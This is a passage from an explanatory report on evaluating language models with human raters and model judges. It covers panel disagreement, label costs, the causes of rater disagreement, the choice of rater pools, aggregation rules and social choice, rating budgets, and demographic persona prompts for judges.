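A split vote is a useful warning of error. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was wrong on 9% of the items where it was unanimous and on 37% of the items where it split. People checking every split item would have caught 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but they would have had to read 68% of all items.

### When models split and when people split

A split among models says little about how people would divide. If six of nine judges pass an answer, the agency can't infer that a third of citizens would object. Each model normally returns the one label it finds most likely, so a split shows that the models differ, which need not correspond to the share of people who hold each view. In Kohli's study, disagreement among the judges had a correlation of only 0.30 with disagreement among people. The panel's votes were also furthest from the human distribution on the items that divided people most.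 (Prompting models to answer as members of particular groups is a separate approach.)

Li and colleagues measured how well a panel's votes reproduce the distribution of human labels. Suppose 60 people in 100 choose one label, 30 a second and 10 a third. A few people picked at random would give a rough estimate of those shares, and asking more people would improve it. On the three language tasks, the votes of 32 models were about as accurate as the labels of 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 random people. The researchers extrapolated that an unlimited number of similar models would raise those figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. On a set of online comments rated for toxicity, the 32 models matched 1.5 people. Five random people would therefore give a better estimate of how opinion divides on an item than any number of such models.

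### Another judge or more labels

The agency can compare extra judges with extra human labels by how much each increases the effective sample size. Suppose it adds judges as accurate as its first one, and the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.44. One judge's verdicts predict 38.5% of the variation in human labels, the average of three judges' verdicts predicts 51%, and the average of nine predicts 57%. The table assumes that the judges also grade another 10,000 answers that have no human labels.

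| Judges on each answer | Human labels | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 321 |
| 3 | 200 | 400 |
| 1 | 250 | 400 |
| 9 | 200 | 456 |
| 1 | 285 | 456 |

Going from one model judge to three takes 20,400 more verdicts and improves the estimate as much as 50 more human labels would, so it saves money only if a label costs more than about 400 times as much as a verdict. Going from three judges to nine takes another 61,200 verdicts and replaces 35 more labels, which saves money only if a label costs more than about 1,750 times as much as a verdict.

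Vaugrante and Hagendorff paid their raters about £9.95 an hour. At that rate, a label that takes 54 seconds, as in the crowdwork study by Schroeder and colleagues, costs about 20 cents. That would buy about 27 to 650 model verdicts at the late-2026 prices that Lukassen and colleagues reported, so a three-judge panel is worth the cost only if the judges are among the cheapest. If an expert label costs $5, the same money would buy roughly 700 to 16,000 verdicts. Three judges are then worth the cost at any of those prices, but nine are worth it only if the judges are cheap.

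All of these plans include at least 200 human labels, because extra judges can't remove a bias that they all share.

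## Human disagreement: error, ambiguity or a difference of view

The calculations with the agency's 200 human labels assumed that each answer has one right label. People often disagree about the label, and a majority vote discards that disagreement before anyone asks what caused it.

Suppose the agency also wants a judge to hide toxic comments on its website. Under the page for an application form, someone writes: "Anyone who can't fill in this form shouldn't be allowed to vote." Ten people rate the comment. Four answer "toxic" and six answer "not toxic", so the gold label is "not toxic", and a judge that answers "toxic" counts as wrong. The split could have three causes:

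- *Slips.* Some raters misread the comment or clicked the wrong button, and would change their answer if they looked again.
- *An unclear item or unclear criteria.* The comment could be a joke about a badly designed form or an insult to someone who has just asked for help with it. The instructions may also not say whether contempt for an unnamed group counts as toxic.
- *A settled difference of view.* The raters understand the comment and the instructions in the same way, but some find such contempt toxic and others find it merely rude.

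### A test for each cause

To detect slips, the agency can ask the same people to rate the same comments again a few weeks later, without showing them their earlier answers. Suppose two different raters disagree on 30% of comments, while one rater asked twice gives different answers on 10%. Let *s* be the 10% and *D* the share of comments on which two raters would disagree if neither slipped. A slip can create a disagreement or hide one, so

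observed disagreement = D·(1 − s) + (1 − D)·s

which gives D = (0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25. Perfectly careful raters would still disagree on a quarter of the comments. The calculation assumes that slips are equally likely on every comment. Some of the 10% may not be slips at all, because a rater who finds both answers reasonable can give one answer in March and the other in April.

The agency could test for ambiguity by rewriting the instructions and giving the task to new raters. The new instructions could show the comment above this one in the thread and state whether contempt for an unnamed group counts, but they must not tell raters which answer to give. If two raters now disagree on 20% of comments, the same formula gives D = 0.125, so unclear wording had caused half of the disagreement that slips didn't explain.

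A difference of view appears as a pattern across a rater's items. One rater might mark 18 of 20 contemptuous jokes as toxic and another only 3, although the two agree about threats and slurs. Slips would affect every kind of comment and go in both directions. If raters have settled views, their earlier labels should help to predict their later ones. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition with a task in which systems predicted how a particular annotator would label an item. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, found that a language model could do this well from examples in its prompt. Such predictions are evidence of a settled view only if they are more accurate than a guess based on how everyone else labelled the item.

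### Inferring one hidden label

The older tradition treats disagreement as error. It assumes that every comment has a true label that nobody observes and that each rater reports it with some error rate. The Dawid–Skene model, which can go wrong when judges on a panel share a bias, belongs to this tradition. For toxicity ratings it works as follows:

1. Give each comment a provisional probability of being toxic, equal to the share of its raters who answered "toxic".
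2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and use them to estimate how common toxic comments are and each rater's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Recalculate each comment's probability from its ratings, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the model has estimated that 20% of comments are toxic. A careful rater, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, calls a comment toxic. Two careless raters, each with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.70, call it not toxic. The odds that it is toxic start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each rating multiplies them:

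0.25 × (0.90/0.05) × (0.40/0.70) × (0.40/0.70) ≈ 1.47

Odds of 1.47 correspond to a probability of about 60%, so the model sides with the careful rater against the majority.

This is the right approach when a question has a definite answer and some raters are careless, as when people check whether the chatbot's advice includes the deadline. When raters nearly agree, even a plain average is enough. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 responses with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so a single gold label loses little information.

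The Dawid–Skene model fails when a minority of raters sees something that the majority misses. Suppose ten raters label 100 comments and all agree that 20 are toxic and 70 are harmless. The other 10 contain a coded insult that three raters recognise from their own community and seven don't. The model estimates that the three raters wrongly flag 10 of 80 harmless comments, and it gives those 10 comments almost no chance of being toxic. Adding more raters in the same proportions would only lower that estimated chance further. A simple vote count would at least record that 30% of raters objected.

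### Keeping the distribution

The other tradition is called *perspectivism*. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes it as rejecting the assumption that every subjective item has a single gold label. Perspectivists keep the individual ratings and study or model the differences between them. The simplest way to do this is with a *soft label*, the distribution of human ratings on an item. The soft label for the comment about the form is 40% toxic and 60% not toxic.

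Perspectivism works best on the coded insult. The soft label records that 30% of raters objected. If the agency also kept each rater's answers, it can see that the same three people objected every time and ask them why. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites several analyses which found that most disagreement in language labelling has systematic causes, such as ambiguity or context, and is not simply carelessness.

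When reviewers disagree because some were careless, a soft label preserves their mistakes. If three of ten reviewers skim the chatbot's advice and miss the deadline, a label of 70% "includes the deadline" and 30% "does not" makes a reading error look like a difference of opinion. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) shows images whose soft labels are spread over several answers even though no annotator chose "unsure", and attributes the spread to annotator noise. A soft label also doesn't settle what to do, so the agency still has to choose between hiding the comment and leaving it up.

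Evaluators who keep distributions need a way to compare them. With *h* for the share of people who choose a label and *j* for the judge's share, two common measures are

total variation distance = ½ × the sum over labels of |h − j|

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence = the sum over labels of h × ln(h / j)

Both are 0 for identical distributions. The table compares three judges with the 40% of people who called the comment toxic.

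| Judge's share for "toxic" | Favours the majority label? | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 80% | No | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 0% | Yes | 0.40 | Infinite |

A judge that always answers "not toxic" agrees perfectly with the gold label, but its total variation distance from the human distribution is the same as that of the judge that favours the wrong side. Its KL divergence is infinite because it gives zero probability to an answer that 40% of people gave. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If the judge's distribution came first in the formula, the divergence would be only 0.51, a much smaller penalty for its false certainty.

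A model can closely match the overall distribution of human preferences while misrepresenting every group. In a hypothetical case from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer option A, and a model predicts the reverse. The overall split is 50–50 for both the people and the model, so the total variation distance between them is zero overall, but it is 0.6 within each group.

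### What a forced choice hides

The ten raters had to choose one answer. Suppose the agency now asks them to tick every answer they find reasonable. Four tick only "toxic", two tick only "not toxic" and four tick both. The answers a rater ticks are that rater's *response set*, and *rating indeterminacy* means that more than one answer is reasonable. The four raters who ticked both had all chosen "not toxic" when they could give only one answer, perhaps to give the author the benefit of the doubt, so only 40% of the raters called the comment toxic, although 80% find that answer reasonable.

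A judge can have exactly the same views as the people but resolve the doubt the other way. The table compares the people with two judges that each rated the comment many times in both formats.

| | Answers "toxic" when forced | Finds "toxic" reasonable | Finds "not toxic" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Judge A, torn as often as people | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Judge B, never torn | 40% | 40% | 60% |

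With forced answers, Judge B appears to match people perfectly and Judge A appears to be 40 points off. The response sets show that Judge A matches people exactly, while Judge B misses half of those who find "toxic" reasonable. If the agency's policy is to hide a comment when at least half of raters find "toxic" a reasonable answer, Judge A correctly hides this one and Judge B wrongly leaves it up.

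A soft label doesn't solve the problem, because it is also built from forced answers. Let β be the share of people answering "not toxic" who would also accept "toxic". The share of all raters who find "toxic" reasonable is then 0.40 + 0.60·β. This is 40% if β is zero, 80% if β is two thirds, as in this example, and 100% if β is one. The comment crosses the agency's threshold once β exceeds one sixth, and collecting more forced answers would not reveal β.

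Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, measured how far this can mislead someone choosing a judge. They had nine commercial models rate items in both formats across 11 tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, factual consistency and relevance. They then picked the best judge by each of the usual agreement measures and tested how well it decided which outputs to filter and estimated how many outputs have some property. Judges chosen on forced answers performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. The first version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), reported 34%, based on five judges and a single set of online comments rated for toxicity.

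Eight AI judges in a preprint differed widely in how they rated doubtful cases, with β ranging from 0.10 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries. On that task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one of the usual measures, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least biased judge. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

The experiment's evidence about people is weaker. The human answers in the existing datasets were all forced, so Guerdan and colleagues constructed human response sets by assuming values of β within the range they had measured in the judges. The 31% therefore depends on people being torn about as often as models are, which the researchers did not check. Their model also assumes that all raters torn over an item are equally likely to settle on a given answer, although some may habitually give authors the benefit of the doubt.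 When few raters were torn, the best measure based on forced answers, KL divergence with the human distribution first, did nearly as well as response sets. Guerdan and colleagues recommend it to evaluators who have only forced answers.

An evaluator who already has many forced answers can recover most of the lost information by collecting both formats on a small subset. In the simulations, about 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as full response sets for choosing judges. For new tasks, Guerdan and colleagues prefer adding a "maybe" option and instructing raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

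Instructions for using a middle option matter because people and models may use it differently. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared models with three human annotators on questions that offered two opposing answers and "Unknown/Hard to Say". For most models, the most common mismatch was that the model chose "hard to say" and the person chose one of the opposing answers. Counting those cases as errors would treat a cautious model the same as one that had reached the opposite conclusion.

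The format also affects the statistical corrections, which move a judge's score towards whatever the human labels record. For comments like this one, PPI would correct Judge A's 80% down towards 40%, as if it were an overstatement.

### Whether models predict human disagreement

A judge that could predict how people will disagree would save much of this work. Ni and colleagues asked models of 8 to 671 billion parameters to estimate the share of people who would apply a given label for hate speech, emotions in online posts or preferences between chatbot answers. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, whose developers had trained them on problems with checkable answers.

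They scored the estimates in two ways. The first is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of people who apply the label, *p*. The second is the correlation between the predicted and actual values of p(1 − p), which is largest when people split evenly, so it measures how well a model identifies the items that divide people. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it predicts that 80% of people will call a comment toxic and only 20% do, it gets the amount of disagreement exactly right but the share wrong by 60 points.

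On items that strongly divided people, the reasoning models beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of matched comparisons. Asking the ordinary models to think step by step improved their estimates in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself was not the problem. Ni and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training, which rewards a single correct answer. They read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and an ordinary one differed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output focused on the guidelines and treated everyone as applying them the same way, while the ordinary model's output took people's different backgrounds into account.

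None of the prompted models did well on these items. The researchers had selected items on which at most two thirds of raters agreed, so always answering "50%" would have been off by at most 17 points. The models' average errors ranged from 19 to 29 points across tasks and settings. The models evidently greatly overestimated agreement, even though they were instructed to consider possible disagreement.

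On randomly chosen items, reasoning models had no clear advantage or disadvantage. For hate speech, the task closest to the agency's, the best prompted model's predictions of disagreement had a correlation of 0.46 with the real disagreement, compared with 0.55 for a much smaller model that the team trained on human ratings. For preferences between chatbot answers, the correlation was 0.23 for the best prompted model and close to zero for the small trained models. Training on human ratings therefore helps on some tasks, but it needs thousands of examples with several ratings each, an expense the agency hoped to avoid.

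How an evaluator obtains its estimate of disagreement matters more than the kind of model. In 95% of comparisons, asking a model what share of people would choose a label predicted disagreement better than asking for its own best guess ten times and counting the answers. Repeated answers mostly measure the model's instability, so if a judge changes its verdict on the comment in two runs out of ten, that doesn't mean 20% of people would disagree. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found that this instability is considerable in judges.

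Ni and colleagues tested only models from early 2025 or before. Studies from 2026 suggest that newer models are better at identifying where people disagree than at measuring how much. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 13 models on texts that three people had labelled, comparing each model with one person at a time. In the studies where human coders were more reliable, the models agreed with that person on about 89% of the clear texts and 66% of the ambiguous ones. This drop is weak evidence about the models, because any judge will find one person's label harder to match when people disagree. The models also disagreed with one another much more on the texts that divided people, which is more informative. In the study of legal philosophy, the models likewise chose "hard to say" on the same kinds of question as the human annotators.

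The shares themselves remain hard to predict. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compares human and model judgments as distributions and finds that models capture the labels but not the uncertainty. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), recent work on the question shows partial alignment that varies by model. These results, together with Li and colleagues' finding that five random people estimate a split better than 32 models, suggest a limited use for model judges. The agency could use the judges' disagreement to find comments that may divide people, but it would still need people to find out how they divide.

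### The price of visible disagreement

Three raters per item are often enough for a majority label, but capturing the spread of opinion generally takes more than ten, according to a study by Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, described in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. At 20 cents a rating, labelling 200 comments would cost the agency $120 with three raters each and $400 with ten. Response sets may add to the cost because raters have to consider every option, although a rater torn between two options may find it quicker to tick both than to choose one.

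Few tasks are clear-cut enough to avoid the expense. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. An evaluator who kept only those items would have an undisputed answer key, but it would cover only the easiest part of the task.

The results are also harder to report. Suppose the website has 1,000 comments. Every rater finds 100 of them toxic, nobody finds 700 toxic, and the other 200 divide people just as the comment about the form does. If a comment counts as toxic when at least half of raters choose that answer, 10% of the comments are toxic. If it counts when at least half find the answer reasonable, 30% are. Both figures are correct, so the agency has to publish the question it asked and the threshold it used along with the number. Half is a common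 threshold, and Civil Comments, a large set of online comments rated for toxicity, uses it. But Guerdan and colleagues stress that the threshold is a policy decision. A site for children, for example, might hide a comment when one rater in five finds it toxic.

The agency can reduce the risk of preserving mistakes by repeating some of the ratings. Repeating 200 of the 2,000 would cost another $40 and give a rough estimate of how often raters make mistakes. The repeats have to include raters on both sides of each split. If the agency rechecked only the dissenters, it would correct their mistakes but not the majority's, and raters would seem to agree more than they do.

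## Choosing raters and combining their judgments

Four of the ten people who rated the comment about the application form called it toxic. Seven of another ten might have. If both groups came from the same population, the difference would be due to chance, and more raters would reduce it. If the second group consisted of people who need help with forms, more raters would only make the difference clearer. An evaluator therefore has to choose a *rater pool*, the population the raters come from, and then a rule for combining their judgments.

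### What each pool can answer

The agency has four obvious pools for its comments:

- Its moderators know whether a comment breaks the website's rules.
- Regular visitors know whether it spoils the site for them.
- People who struggle with forms are the target of this comment, and know whether it would stop them asking for help.
- A sample of all citizens would show what the public is willing to tolerate.

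These are different questions, so a label from one pool isn't a more accurate version of a label from another.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) compared the safety judgments of two pools of raters. They asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They recorded each rater's gender, age group and ethnicity, and removed 19 raters for careless work. In-house safety experts also labelled every conversation. The expert label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30%, and the reverse was true on 4%.

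The experts also write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have applied rules that the public doesn't share. The majority threshold matters too, because a conversation that 45% of people found unsafe still counted as safe.

Every rater saw every conversation, so researchers can compare groups on identical material. But each ethnic group has only 13 to 25 raters, so the share of a group that gives one conversation a particular rating has a standard error of about 10 percentage points or more.

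PRISM has many more raters, but no two of them rated the same answer. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 models about topics of their own choice and scored the answers. Each score is linked to a profile of the person who gave it. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. But participants in different regions also asked about different things and rated different answers, so taste isn't the only possible cause of these differences.

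Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting different groups of people choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people from a US sample designed to match the census, and imposed that group's favourite model on the rest. When all 100 were white, the average outcome for the whole population was better than with a representative 100, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular model was the first choice only 45% of the time when shown beside three others chosen at random.

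### When the pool changes the result

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares expert and crowdworker judgments in MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair of chatbot answers. For 2,885 pairs of answers, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these pairs, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

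Some of those reversals would occur even if all the raters came from one pool. Suppose 80% of people in both pools prefer the same answer in every comparison. If each pool supplies a pair of raters who agree with each other, the two pairs will still pick opposite winners 11% of the time. Jha gives no such baseline, so the 9.2% doesn't show how far the pools differ. Better evidence is that three model judges agreed with the crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts. A judge's agreement with humans therefore depends partly on which humans the evaluator hired.

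Both pools ranked the six models in the same order, because most of the differences between the pools cancelled out in the averages. This was partly luck, since the two closest models were only 0.8 points apart and changing the pool typically moved a model's win rate by 1.9 points. Jha estimates that changing the pool would change at least one model's rank in 28% of six-model rankings, 86% of ten-model rankings and nearly all twenty-model rankings. This is a strict standard, because even a swap between two neighbours near the bottom counts.

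Some groups rank models quite differently. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) collected comparisons of 28 models from 23,404 people in Britain and the United States. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium came second among British participants under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 or over. Many of the lower-ranked models were nearly tied, so a shift of several places may reflect a small difference in scores.

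In other tasks the choice of group hardly matters. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), rankings of persuasiveness by people of different ages, genders and politics nearly all matched the overall ranking. The ranking by people over 70 differed most, but that group had only 58 people. Evaluators can't know in advance whether the choice of group will matter for their task, so they need a pilot study that records who gave each rating.

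### Two versions of a chatbot

Suppose the agency must choose between two versions of its chatbot. Version A uses precise official wording, and version B uses plainer wording. 80% of the citizens who will use the chatbot are fluent in the official language, and 20% read it as a second language. The table shows the share of each group that finds each version acceptable, followed by the results of several rules for combining these judgments.

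| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent readers (80% of people) | 90% | 75% |
| Second-language readers (20%) | 30% | 70% |
| Headcount | **78%** | 74% |
| Groups weighted equally | 60% | **72.5%** |
| Worst-off group | 30% | **70%** |
| Product of the two groups' shares | 0.27 | **0.525** |

In a *majority vote* on whether each version is acceptable, both pass, so this method doesn't produce a winner. *Headcount* weights every person equally, and A wins by four points.

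*Group weights* can reverse that result. If *w* is the weight given to second-language readers, A scores 0.90 − 0.60*w* and B scores 0.75 − 0.05*w*, so B wins once *w* exceeds 0.15/0.55, or about 27%. B therefore wins if the two groups are weighted equally, but it would also win if they were weighted by headcount and second-language readers made up 30% of users. The agency needs to know what share of the chatbot's users are second-language readers before it debates which weights are fair.

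*Mean scores* reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose people give a version 7 out of 10 if they find it acceptable and 4 if they don't, except that second-language readers who reject A give it 0 because they can't use it at all. A's mean score is then 5.8 and B's is 6.2, so B wins even though every person has the same weight. However, people may use the scale differently, so that one person's 4 means the same as another's 6. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their 100-point scores are harder to compare between people than rankings would be.

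The *worst-off group* rule protects small groups but gives no weight to the others. A version acceptable to 71% of both groups would beat B, although fewer people overall would accept it. The rule is also sensitive to noise. If 22 groups all have a true acceptance rate of 75% and each has 50 raters, the lowest measured rate will be about 63% on average. Chance alone will determine which group appears worst off.

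Some rules reward *agreement across opposed groups*. Community Notes, which adds context to posts on the social network X, publishes a note only when people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. A simple rule of this kind multiplies together the share of each group that approves. If another ten percentage points of second-language readers approved of A, its product would rise by a third, while the last ten points of fluent readers would raise it by only a ninth. Such a rule works only if the groups are divided on the question at hand. Left-wing and right-wing readers could both approve of A even if no second-language reader could follow it.

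The agency can also *report the groups separately* by publishing the first two rows of the table. This keeps any differences between the groups visible, but the agency must still pick a version, and the number of rows grows quickly if it reports combinations of age, language and disability. Wu and Bodhwani point out that such narrow groups may have too few respondents to support an estimate, and that overlapping groups can't simply be averaged into a total.

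Whichever rule the agency prefers, it can recruit the groups in different proportions from those it uses for weighting. With 200 raters in the population's proportions, only 40 would be second-language readers, and the standard error of their acceptance rate for A would be 7.2 points. With 100 raters from each group, that standard error falls to 4.6 points. After weighting back to 80% and 20%, the standard error of A's headcount score rises only from 2.4 to 2.6 points. Petrova and colleagues did this, recruiting similar numbers of people from 22 groups and then weighting the results to match the census.

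### Juries of a chosen composition

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let an evaluator set the weights by filling seats on a jury, for example with six fluent and six second-language readers. Their system starts from a model trained on the individual ratings of 17,280 people, and judges a new comment in three steps:

1. Draw twelve of those people at random who fit the seats.
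2. Predict how each of them would rate the comment, and average the predictions.
3. Repeat this with many other juries of the same composition, and return the median jury's result.

The variation in verdicts between juries shows how much a verdict depends on which jurors happen to be chosen. When 18 moderators of online communities composed juries to judge toxic comments, their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data implied and changed 14% of the classifications.

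The jurors are real people, but a model predicts their ratings without showing them the comment. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the predictions differed from an individual's actual rating by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels. Averaging the predictions for twelve jurors reduces random errors, but an error in predicting how a whole group reacts would affect every juror from that group. An evaluator could also keep changing the jury's composition until it gave the desired verdict, so the agency should fix the composition before it sees any results.

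### Whether any rule is neutral

The case against neutral rules comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. He proved that no such rule can meet four modest conditions at once:

- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
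- The order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always decides the result.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. The *Copeland rule* counts how many rivals each answer beats by majority. X beats both others by 60% to 40%, so X wins. The *Borda rule* scores each answer by the average share of raters who prefer it to each rival. X scores (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6, while Y scores (0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.7, so Y wins. If the evaluator removes Z, which nobody ranks first, the Borda winner changes from Y to X, which breaks Arrow's third condition.

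This affects how developers train reward models. The usual method gives each answer a score so that the difference between two scores predicts how many people prefer one answer to the other. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, this method ranks answers by the Borda rule. Many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority label, which makes the method rank answers by the Copeland rule instead. In the example, this step looks like data cleaning but changes the winner from Y to X. The Borda rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them, and critics object that this rewards blandness.

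*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls such training a "hidden ballot box". It cites Conitzer and colleagues, who argue that disagreement can't be eliminated, so developers should choose a principled way to combine views instead of looking for one true preference.

One reply is that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority is the only rule for such a choice that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single change of mind break a tie. This is a good defence of one person, one vote, but it doesn't establish who should vote or why a mild preference among fluent readers should outweigh other people's inability to use the chatbot at all.

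In practice, different rules often agree. If the developers made A's wording clear enough for 75% of second-language readers without losing any fluent ones, A would win under every rule in the table. The agency can apply several rules and argue about values only when the results conflict.

*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) proposes choosing a rule by its consistency. Consistency is useful, but it doesn't settle which rule is fair. Headcount will usually give more stable results than the worst-off rule because it rests on more raters, but this stability doesn't justify ignoring a small group.

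It may also be possible to avoid a single collective choice. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, imagine a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% another. Always giving the popular answer disappoints 49% of users every time, and giving each answer in proportion to its support disappoints everyone about half the time. They propose a reward model that adapts to each user. Similarly, the agency could offer both versions of the chatbot and let citizens choose. It can't do this with the comment about the form, which is either visible to everyone or hidden.

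### More items or more raters

With 1,000 ratings, the agency could collect one on each of 1,000 comments, ten on each of 100, or a hundred on each of 10. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated such choices using real ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety and other subjective qualities. The researchers created one artificial model that answered as people do and another that was slightly worse, then checked how many ratings a statistical test needed to tell them apart. The team, from Google and Rochester, recommends more than ten raters per item for capturing the spread of opinion.

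On every dataset, a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough for at least one measure of performance. Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the best split between items and raters depends on the measure. Evaluators should generally add items if they only want to know whether a model matches the majority label, but they should add raters if they want to know whether it matches the whole range of opinion.

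*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice each.

The number of ratings per item is a separate choice from the number of people in the pool. Suppose *m* people each rate *n* randomly chosen comments. The variance of their overall average is

(variance between people + variance within a person's ratings / n) / m

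Barreto and colleagues derive an error bound with the same two parts for reward models. More ratings from the same people reduce only the second part, so some error remains however many comments they rate. The table assumes that 60% of ratings are "not toxic", and that raters' long-run rates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| People | Comments rated by each | Standard error of the average |
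|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 points |

Having a thousand people rate one comment each gives the most precise average, but the agency would have to recruit and instruct all of them, and couldn't tell whether a rating was someone's settled view or a mistake. Having a hundred people rate ten comments each is nearly as precise and shows how each person tends to rate.

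The first simulations ignored these patterns and treated ratings of different items as unrelated. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling raters together with all of their ratings. The table gives the smallest total number of ratings needed to identify the worse model on the DICES conversations. The worse model was a copy of the better one with 30% or 20% of its responses altered at random.

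| | Raters treated as unrelated across items | Raters tracked across items |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label, 30% altered | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Distribution of labels, 30% altered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Majority label, 20% altered | 25,000 | Not reached at 50,000 |
| Distribution of labels, 20% altered | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Tracking raters did not change the budget for the easier comparison, but it raised the best number of raters per conversation for the distribution from 40 to 100. For the harder comparison, the majority label became useless at every budget tested. On a set of social media comments that small groups of people had rated in batches, tracking the batches raised the budget from 500 ratings to between 1,000 and 2,500 on most measures. These figures are approximate because the tested budgets rose in large steps. The simulations also had to reuse the same 350 conversations and 123 people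 many times.

The DICES results are also an exception to the advice to use few raters for majority labels. With 30% of responses altered, the best design for the majority label still had 40 raters per conversation, probably because a few raters are a poor sample of the majority view when opinion is divided. One rater was enough for each social media comment. The agency should therefore expect $200, the cost of 1,000 ratings at 20 cents each, to cover only a first attempt. A study that compares groups needs more ratings, because ten raters per comment, chosen in proportion to the population, would include only two second-language readers.

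### Asking a judge to answer as a member of a group

Recruiting members of small groups is expensive, so an evaluator may instead tell a judge model to answer as one of them. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this with 23 open-weight models, which rated how polite, intimate or offensive short texts were on a five-point scale. They compared each model's distribution of answers with the ratings that members of the group gave the same texts. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1, and moving every rating one step in the wrong direction lowers it by 0.25.

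When the prompt named no demographic group, the judges' answers were on average closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Leaving the group out therefore still favors some raters' judgments over others', and the evaluator hasn't chosen which.

Telling the judge to answer as a member of a particular group had almost no effect on average for the 12 instruction-tuned models, the kind that evaluators normally use as judges. It helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged. But the effect went in opposite directions for different groups. On offensiveness, telling the judge to answer as a Black person lowered the similarity between its ratings and those of Black raters by 0.074. The drop was 0.087 for Black women.

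For each group, the next table shows the real difference between its offensiveness ratings and the overall human average, alongside the change the prompt caused. Both use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group named in the prompt | Real difference | Change in the judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |

The prompt exaggerated the difference for Black raters and created one for women that was absent from the human ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that it activates a stereotype of the group. The more a judge's offensiveness ratings rose, the more its similarity to human raters fell, which suggests that many judges were already rating the comments too high. Larger models matched people better overall but responded no better to the prompts.

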